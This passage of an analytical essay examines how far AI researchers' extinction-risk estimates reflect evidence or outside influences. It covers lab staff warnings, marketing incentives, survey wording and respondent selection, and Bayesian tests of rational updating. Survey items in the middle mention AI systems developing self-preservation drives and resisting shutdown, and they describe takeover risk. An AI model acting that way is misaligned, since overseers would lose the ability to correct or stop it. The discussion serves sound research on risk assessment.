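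Hubinger had incentives both to raise his estimate and to lower it. A high estimate makes his own research more important. But he was also saying publicly that his employer, Anthropic, lacked a solution to the problem he is in charge of, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. His statement would be more striking if Anthropic punished such remarks. He still had his job, and colleagues joined in, so employees there may have been able to say such things without much penalty.

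Others soon followed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine researchers and executives, including Anthropic's Anna Wang, who called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI agreed that the pace was terrifying but said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls these statements a preference cascade, meaning that people who had kept an unpopular opinion to themselves spoke up once they saw that others shared it. That would fit Coxon's account of private fear. But imitation can lead people to speak up as well as to keep quiet, and someone who was unsure may have stated a firm view a few days later because everyone around her was doing so.

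Resignations also have other causes, and news reports tend not to distinguish between them. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that Coxon was right, but the NDTV commentary links Turner's departure to a contract with the Pentagon. A few weeks later, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over the company's safety culture. According to thezvi, Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk.

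### The Palisade testimonies

At the end of September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with current and former staff of the large AI companies. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters report on the interviews as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The speakers said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that the companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, an ambitious employee has a reason to keep a high risk estimate to herself. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

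Palisade Research has interests of its own. It raises money from donors, and in its appeal *Help keep AI under human control* it tells them that its experiments have served as a compelling example of the control problem. It also chose the speakers for its interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had published 12 of 22 recorded interviews and concedes that the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. The only speaker from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had left the company and founded Palisade.

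These are good reasons not to use the videos to estimate what the average employee thinks, but they are weaker reasons to doubt the individual figures. AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in December 2024, in which 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. SMARTmania gives the median answer as 10%. Nanda's "at least 10%" is close to that, although his question was narrower and only about a tenth of those invited took part in the survey. Irving's coin-toss estimate is well above the median.

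Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind raised the question of incentives herself, telling viewers that they should definitely distrust what she says because the company pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* considers this the most honest answer in the series. Viewers can't tell from her advice whether to be more or less worried than she is, since they should be more worried only if, for example, her salary makes her less worried than she should be.

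### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Merchant (2026) says in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Newton (2026), a journalist who thinks people should take the warnings seriously, grants in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the companies are flawed messengers, open to charges of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the firms it covers). Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Each of these charges would lead us to expect different behaviour from the companies.

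Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger of AI in the early 2000s, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell products. Marketing could still explain why they repeat the warnings, and which ones they choose to repeat.

A reputation for caution has commercial value. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei credited Anthropic's sales partly to its safety work, since businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. That gives the company a motive to talk about safety, but mainly to say that it is good at it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence would not reassure these customers.

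A company using fear for regulatory capture would lobby for strict rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Before the government could halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove an imminent risk to a federal court, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would be enough to get such an order. The bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. This looks more like an attempt to secure one light set of national rules than an attempt to burden competitors. A company that really expected danger might still write such a bill if it distrusted the government more than itself,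 but the bill is evidence that Anthropic's lobbying doesn't fully match its public warnings.

In late September, Reuters reported on the unpublished prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, and the company filed a public version in October. Both versions include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The public version has 335 pages, and 93 of them concern risks.

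Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that few companies, if any, have told investors that their kind of product might end the human race. The law partly explains why Anthropic did. A company selling shares in the United States must disclose what could go wrong, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out, and investors can sue over a danger it left out but rarely over one it included. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, says such long lists are common. A careful lawyer would include an existential risk at a probability of 1% as readily as at 20%, so the warning is very weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is.

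Legal caution doesn't explain everything, because SpaceX, which owns another AI developer and faced the same law, devoted only 38 of 277 pages to risks. But the risk section of a prospectus would be an odd place to advertise, since the founders could promote the company in their letter to shareholders in the same document.

The charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing is weakest against individuals who lose by speaking, such as Coxon, who gave up shares. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Zeteo, wrote that he would burn his shares to the ground for a 1% better chance of survival, but this is weaker evidence because he has not had to do it. The charge is stronger against executives. Amodei and Altman called in September for the industry to slow down, and both their companies released new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

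If every warning from an AI company were pure marketing, the companies would issue the warnings whether or not AI was dangerous, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. A listener who had raised her estimate from 5% to 10% because of the warnings should then return to 5%. She would have no reason to go lower, because a company that exaggerates its product's power hasn't shown that the product is harmless.

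### Is reassurance self-interest?

People worried about AI risk, in turn, accuse those who play it down of protecting their income. The accusation fits some cases. A company facing a new safety law has an obvious reason to call the danger speculative, and the tobacco reviews show how reliably scientists with a financial interest can reach conclusions that suit it.

But a stake in AI doesn't predict a low estimate very well. Yann LeCun put the risk at effectively zero while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Amodei, who had a larger fortune and at least as much to lose from public alarm, gave 10% to 25%. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed had less money at stake than the company researchers but were more sceptical.

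Coxon's claim is a better version of the charge because it concerns the difference between what the same people say in public and in private. A company's staff could answer a risk question anonymously, with the executives' answers counted separately, and anyone could then compare the executives' anonymous estimates with those they give in interviews. Coxon would be right about strategic reporting if the anonymous estimates were much higher, but the executives might still be fooling themselves if the two matched.

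If reassurance about AI risk turns out to be self-interested, it should be treated like marketing. A listener who lowered her risk estimate because of it should return to her earlier estimate, but not go above it.

### A story for either sign

Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a backup plan in case present safety methods fail. The introduction to his 2026 lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives his view that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. A critic could attribute this estimate to his role at the research centre, but could also have attributed an estimate of 1% to his board seat.

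Critics can find an incentive to explain the risk estimate of almost anyone in the debate. They can say that a safety researcher exaggerates the danger because her job depends on it, or plays it down to stay on good terms with AI companies. They can say that a developer plays down the danger to protect profits, or sounds worried as a form of advertising. Similar explanations are available in debates about nuclear war and climate change. Because such an explanation would fit any estimate equally well, it gives no reason to think that a particular estimate is biased.

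The objection doesn't show that incentives are harmless. Hong and Kubik could measure an incentive because they knew what the brokerages wanted before they looked at the analysts' careers. To do the same for AI, a critic has to say in advance whose estimate they expect an incentive to move, in which direction and roughly how far.

The most common accusation against safety researchers looks weaker once those details are specified. Many of them have skills that AI companies pay very well for, so money would be more likely to lower their risk estimates than raise them. Status is a more plausible motive, since a researcher who announced that the problem was mostly solved would lose standing among colleagues who disagree. If status is raising their estimates, safety researchers should give lower estimates anonymously than in public. This is the opposite of what Coxon says about executives, and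 the same anonymous poll could test both claims.

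## How survey wording and the choice of respondents change the reported number

An anonymous poll gives people little reason to misstate their risk estimates, but the result still depends on how the pollsters phrase the question and who replies. Two polls of the same field can produce very different numbers even if nobody changes their mind. The best evidence comes from the surveys behind the familiar 5% median for AI researchers.

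### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352, 738, 2,778 and, in 2024, 1,580 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey, from October 2023. The team looked up everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found about 18,500 working email addresses. More people replied in a trial when offered $50, so the team offered it to everyone, and 15% replied.

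For several topics, the survey software randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions. Large random groups should have much the same beliefs on average, so if one group gives clearly different answers, the wording probably caused the difference. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question.

### Three questions about extinction

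Each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the question came in three versions:

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

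Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than people asked about AI advances in general, as a smaller group had in 2022. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar mistake in 1983. Students gave a higher probability to a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood than other students gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Naming a cause probably makes an event easier to imagine.

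The medians make the difference look larger than it was. People tend to write round numbers, so a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half its members give 10% or more. The share who gave 10% or more ranged only from 41% to 51% across the three versions. The median for the question about control was twice the median for AI advances in general, but the mean was only about a fifth higher.

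The choice of average changes the reported number more than the choice of question version here. For the 1,321 people who answered the most general question, a journalist could truthfully report either the median risk estimate, 5%, or the mean, 16%, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

All respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines able to outperform people at every task would exist. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%. This is lower than the mean for any of the extinction questions, although the assumption and the wider category should both have made it higher. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide up probability tend to start with equal shares and adjust them too little. An equal share is 20% with five outcomes,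 but 50% with only two, catastrophe and no catastrophe.

Wording doesn't always matter. Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. One version of the question added work on biased AI systems to the examples of such research, but this made no detectable difference to the answers.

### Two dates for human-level AI

Timelines are much more sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When 774 people answered a similar question about every occupation, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, but the two dates are 69 years apart.

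Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years between the estimates for tasks and occupations in their earlier surveys, and don't know the reason. Only the respondents estimating tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those estimating occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when the machines would be possible.

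The answer format also mattered. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and filled in the number of years. The others received fixed periods, such as 20 years, and filled in the probability. The first group expected it would take 17 years to develop machines that could do every task, and the second group expected 34. AI Impacts weighted the two formats equally and reported 2047. It would have reported 2040 using only the first format and 2057 using only the second, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

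These differences can affect risk estimates, since someone who doesn't expect such machines until 2116 has less reason to fear that they will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

Pollsters can also misstate what a figure means when they report it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first published as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if she expected that share of panelists to call it rapid. The Institute corrected the wording after a reader objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

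### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found the largest framing effect on record in a test with college graduates. Some gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others gave it as "1 in X", after reading examples of rare events such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, reports that the second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

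Both the format and the examples changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Respondents writing a percentage will probably choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. With "1 in X" they can easily go lower by making X larger. The lightning figure may also have pulled answers toward it.

Grace doubts that the AI researchers' answer of 5% really stands for a tiny probability. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million, but felt obliged to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents wrote 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about superhuman machines have probably come across other rare dangers, yet their median was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about such machines. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that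 the odds format may not give more reliable answers.

These are good arguments against the idea that researchers have a tiny probability in mind and misreport it, but they are weaker if many researchers have no probability in mind. A person who has never considered the question has to make up a number on the spot, and may well answer 5% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. AI Impacts already assigns question versions at random, so it could test this by giving some researchers the odds format.

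### Worries that researchers name themselves

Some critics think that asking for a probability of extinction suggests that the danger is serious. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, avoided this by asking an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In summer 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. It analysed 4,260 responses and sorted the 3,718 answers to the open question into 51 categories.

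Only about 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as evidence that AI safety work focuses too much on long-term dangers.

But the two figures don't conflict, because the 3% is the share of people who named extinction as their main worry, while the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys is the probability of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and is certain that fake news will get worse could easily name fake news instead.

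Respondents in the two surveys may also have had similar priorities. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved, 86% of respondents answered "substantial" or "extreme" for false information and 79% for the manipulation of public opinion. The London respondents named similar worries without being given a list.

The London figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts counted severe, permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Adding all three categories to existential risk could bring the total as high as 10%, though some answers belonged to more than one category and many of the answers about control may have been about smaller harms.

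O'Donovan and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to name bias (8% against 4%). Researchers in companies named hype more often than other researchers did (7% against 4%), and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). The paper reports no such difference by gender or sector for existential risk. Researchers' expectations of AI mattered more. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was five times as likely as the first to name hype. A survey that happened to reach more researchers who think AGI is inevitable would therefore find more concern about existential risk.

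### Who replies

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 90% put the risk at 2% and 10% put it at 30%, so the mean is 4.8%. A survey gets honest answers from 30% of the more worried researchers and 10% of the others. It therefore receives 30 answers of 30% and 90 answers of 2%, and reports a mean of 9%. If the response rates were reversed, the reported mean would be 3%.

The median would have stayed at 2% throughout, so it is usually a safer figure to report. But it can move when opinion is more evenly divided. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people who held that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of the field, and the field's true median would be below 5%.

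AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", though the invitation linked to earlier surveys and some people may have recognised the organisers. The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%.

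This partly supports Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract junior people because they have fewer emails to deal with. But the imbalance may not have changed the results much. Citation count had no significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI, and the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both academia and industry. Researchers who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and their median was 10%, so more replies from them would, if anything, have raised the overall figure.

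A harder problem is that some people decline to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the field's concern.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Those people could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the same number skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%. She knows of a few people who refused to take the survey because of their views, but thinks they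 are rare.

Her best evidence against the objection about selection comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared extinction, and their median was also 5%, so the figure probably did not come from an excess of committed worriers. But people who had hardly thought about the subject are also the most likely to have made up a number on the spot, which makes their answers the most vulnerable to the objection about format.

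Self-selection could have skewed the London survey at least as much. It offered no payment, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the number whose answers the team analysed.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could raise or lower risk estimates. Researchers who expect AI to become very powerful may think it more dangerous for that reason, or they may have entered the field because they expected it to do a lot of good.

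### Funding and the choice of questions

Some researchers have also suggested that the effective altruism movement may have influenced how AI Impacts' survey frames its questions about existential risk. The AI safety funder Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and Scientific American reports that other backers of effective altruism have supported the organisation.

Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please a particular funder. Much of the money pays respondents, to get replies from people who would otherwise ignore the survey, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to create it. She also points out that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

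These are good reasons to think the team is honest, but a funder can still influence public debate by deciding which questions researchers can afford to ask. An organisation worried about extinction will pay for questions about extinction, and the answers will produce headlines about it. The London team had its own view, that a few powerful voices had given extreme threats too much prominence, and it chose an open question that people could answer without considering extinction. Neither question is neutral, though the results of both surveys can be accurate.

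Dietterich objects that some questions require people to assume that human-level machines will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The question about five outcomes does require this, but the three extinction questions refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so a respondent who doubts that human-level machines are possible can give a lower answer. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, says that the survey encourages baseless speculation because it doesn't specify how extinction would happen. He may be right that the answers are poorly grounded, but specifying a mechanism might not lower them, since the version that named one, a failure to control AI, had the highest median.

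### Choosing a career in AI safety

One response to these problems is to survey people who study AI risk for a living. They know the arguments better, but they are also a selected group. Suppose the same 1,000 people are students choosing a career, with 900 estimating the risk at 2% and 100 at 30%. If 20% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the new profession has 29 members, 20 of them worried. Before any of them has learned anything more about the risk, their average estimate is about 21%, compared with 4.3% among the remaining students.

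Safety researchers who become reassured and AI developers who become alarmed may both look for other work, so selection continues after hiring. We should therefore expect safety researchers to give higher risk estimates than AI developers even if their work taught them nothing about the risk, and the gap alone is weak evidence that they have learned something. Likewise, AI developers' low estimates are weak evidence that building AI reveals how safe it is.

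Field asked 111 experts how well they knew several ideas from safety research, to see whether familiarity goes with concern. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

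Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Who took part in the survey is another plausible explanation. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than the others rated theirs, this small group alone could produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 between that knowledge and agreement that the risks are overstated, even if knowledge made no difference among the other respondents. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to respond.

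The questions also tested vocabulary as much as understanding. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some evidently accepted the idea without being familiar with the term. Field links scepticism to ignorance of safety research, but a sceptic could reply that ignorance of how present systems work might explain others' concern about AI, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

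Field included a small experiment that helps test whether unfamiliarity keeps people sceptical. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the warnings should have made people more concerned. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. But a few minutes of reading gives people much less knowledge than real familiarity with the subject, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. With about 22 readers for each passage, Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

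## Tests for telling non-evidential influence from evidence

Field could decide at random who read a warning about AI, but usually nobody has that much control. People revise their risk estimates over years, after reading and hearing things that no one else recorded, and outsiders disagree about how strong the evidence was. Outsiders can still learn something from the estimates, because rational revision follows a few rules whatever the evidence is. They can also change one influence on purpose, or find a case where it changed by accident, and see whether the estimates change with it.

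### The martingale property

A rational person's present credence equals her expected future credence, which is the average of the credences she might later hold, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

The woman whose estimate was 5% pictured 1,000 worlds, 50 of them dangerous, before a laboratory test. A bad result would leave 20 dangerous worlds out of 210, or 9.5%, and a good one would leave 30 out of 790, or 3.8%. She gives the bad result a 21% chance and the good one 79%, so her estimate after the test will average 0.21 × 9.5% + 0.79 × 3.8%, or 5%. The average must equal her current estimate because the test only sorts the worlds into two groups, which still contain 50 dangerous worlds between them. If she expected her estimate to average 8% next year, she would already have reason to say 8% today.

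Under this rule, a rational person can still often predict the direction of her next revision. The woman above thinks it 79% likely that her estimate will fall. Carlsmith, whose essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies the rule to this subject, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Her confidence will almost certainly rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

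The same picture limits the chance of a large rise in an estimate. Someone at 1% has ten dangerous worlds in her thousand. Suppose she sets each world aside when her evidence there first brings her to 10%. At least a tenth of these worlds must be dangerous, and she has only ten dangerous ones, so she can set aside at most 100. She should therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. In general, the chance that a credence ever grows to x times its present size is at most 1 in x.

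This limit is strict for people with extreme views. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. He has since called this too generous, and doubts that such estimates make much sense. Carlsmith points out that someone with this credence should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that she will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The limit also applies to the probability of survival, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that her estimate will ever fall to 99%.

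It also affects people who are waiting for a particular signal. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk below 0.1% and says she will take it seriously once a leading journal publishes the case for it. If such a paper would raise her estimate above 1%, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of one within ten years, that possibility alone should already put her estimate above 0.1%.

To show that someone has broken the rule, a critic has to predict that person's revisions from information the person already had. Laboratory staff who have seen an unpublished test result can predict how outsiders will react to it, but the outsiders are not irrational for failing to predict their own reaction. Shared news can also make a group seem to break the rule when it hasn't. If 40 out of 100 researchers go from 1% to 10%, that is four times the expected limit for independent histories, but if they all reacted to the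 same surprising model, the hundred histories are closer to a single observation of one unlikely event.

### Feelings that lag behind beliefs

Carlsmith wrote the essay after noticing that people became much more worried about AI when they tried a new model such as GPT-4. This was reasonable if the model surprised them, but many had expected AI to improve quickly, and he thinks their gut feelings had not caught up with what they believed. He too had expected language models to improve quickly, and was still shaken when he used one. When he read a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated village, he felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, though a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to somebody building such a village.

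His main example concerns a future model, GPT-6. A person thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If she would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% after meeting such a system, and at 10% otherwise, her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is still an abstraction, so when she imagines it she says 20% rather than 50%, and arrives at 18%. Then the system comes out, just as she expected, and she goes to 50%. In principle, somebody could make money from her. She would agree today to sell, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she thinks it would be worth $20. When the time comes she thinks it is worth $50. (Collecting the winnings would be a problem.)

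Carlsmith believes he made this mistake in 2021, when he published an estimate of 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. He had also put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by that date at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if those systems exist, so his estimates implied 92% confidence in safety in that case. He realised that he did not expect to feel nearly that calm in such a world, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

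One easy test is for forecasters to write down now what their estimate would be if AI systems reached some particular level by 2028, and what it would be if they didn't. Suppose a forecaster writes 20% for the case where the systems arrive. They do arrive, nothing else surprises her, and she now says 50%. Her estimate has moved much further than she thought the event warranted. Worried forecasters could do the same for good news, such as a reliable method of supervising systems more capable than people.

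The test would show that one of the two estimates was wrong but not which one, and the essay is most open to challenge on this point. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she would be foolish to raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts the example and says that whether to trust one's future reaction is a judgement call. He tends to trust his because his future self will have seen more, and he would trust it equally if it turned out to be calmer. That is reasonable, but the martingale property applies only to future estimates that a person expects to reach by weighing evidence well. Someone who expects fear of AI to distort her judgement has no reason to change her present estimate on that account.

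Growing worry can also be rational, even for a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely. Katja Grace suggested an example to Carlsmith. You are in a boat on a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it is 10% likely to be big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You are therefore 80% sure that in a mile you will have seen no sign and will think the risk is 10%. Someone who expects AGI but thinks people will probably survive it is in a similar position, and her estimate may creep up for years before it falls. But the missing sign only explains a rise from 8% to 10%, not a jump to 50%.

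A more basic objection is that people don't have a complete set of probabilities in their heads. Someone asked how likely it is that a potato will be the next president may say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, 1 in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, she should have been almost certain that she would never make such a change. The change shows only that neither number meant much. Carlsmith reports that his own concern about AI varies from day to day, and Grace's explanation is that a person can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, much of the change in people's estimates comes from which arguments they happen to remember at the time.

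People also shouldn't avoid correcting an estimate just to look consistent. Someone who discovers that her estimate was far too low should just say "oops", as Carlsmith does, even if the old estimate implied that she would almost certainly never change it. A sudden large revision may happen when a non-evidential influence stops affecting her estimate.

### Movement and uncertainty

Checking a revision against the martingale property requires knowing what the forecaster expected, which forecasters rarely record. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only the sequence of estimates. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when she is certain either way. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in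 uncertainty, so larger changes in her estimates should, on average, come with a larger fall in uncertainty.

They illustrate this with the question of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The starting probability is 25%, so the starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

| Tosses | Chance | Estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
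| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails first | 1/2 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, exactly the uncertainty that the tosses removed. To see why this always works, take one revision from p to q. A little algebra gives:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By the martingale property, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. If a group of estimates shows more movement than learning, the formula implies that the excess came from estimates drifting back towards 50%.

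Suppose a researcher's risk estimate goes 10%, 30%, 10%, 30%, 10%. Each of the four changes is 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, so the total movement is 0.16, and she ends up exactly as uncertain as she began. Her initial uncertainty was 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and it can't fall below zero, so her expected movement over her whole life was at most 0.09. Her actual movement is already nearly twice that.

This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it sounds, because a rational person's movement can be well above its expected value by chance. Movement is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. This test therefore allows a rational person to show that much movement up to 56% of the time (0.09/0.16). The 1-in-x limit gives a tighter bound for this exact path. Going from 10% to 30% has a chance of at most 1/3,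 and coming back has a chance of at most 7/9, because the probability of safety rises from 70% to 90%. Doing both twice has a chance of at most about 7%. Even so, a critic who picked her out because of her zigzags has picked the person most likely to look irrational by chance.

If someone started at 10%, we would need a movement (the sum of squared changes in their estimate) of 1.8 to reject rationality at the usual 5% level from movement alone. Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold to 1.64, which still requires more than forty moves between 10% and 30%.

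They get better results by pooling many people and questions, and recommend a total movement of at least 3. They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had made nearly 600,000 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% too much on average. This was partly a personal trait, because volunteers whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second.

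AI risk estimates would be much harder to test in this way. A researcher who goes once from 5% to 10% contributes a movement of 0.0025, so it would take 1,200 such researchers to reach a total of 3. They would all be answering one question and reading much the same news, whereas the volunteers answered 291 questions. The test also doesn't work on timelines given in years unless the forecaster reports how uncertain she is about the date. A date has no upper limit, so almost any series of swings could be rational for someone who thinks very distant dates are possible.

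Random noise can also add movement, as when a person who believes 10% throughout carelessly writes 8%, 12% and 9%. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain their volunteers' excess movement only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief of 50%, which they find implausible. Noise of that size is more plausible among people who have barely thought about extinction.

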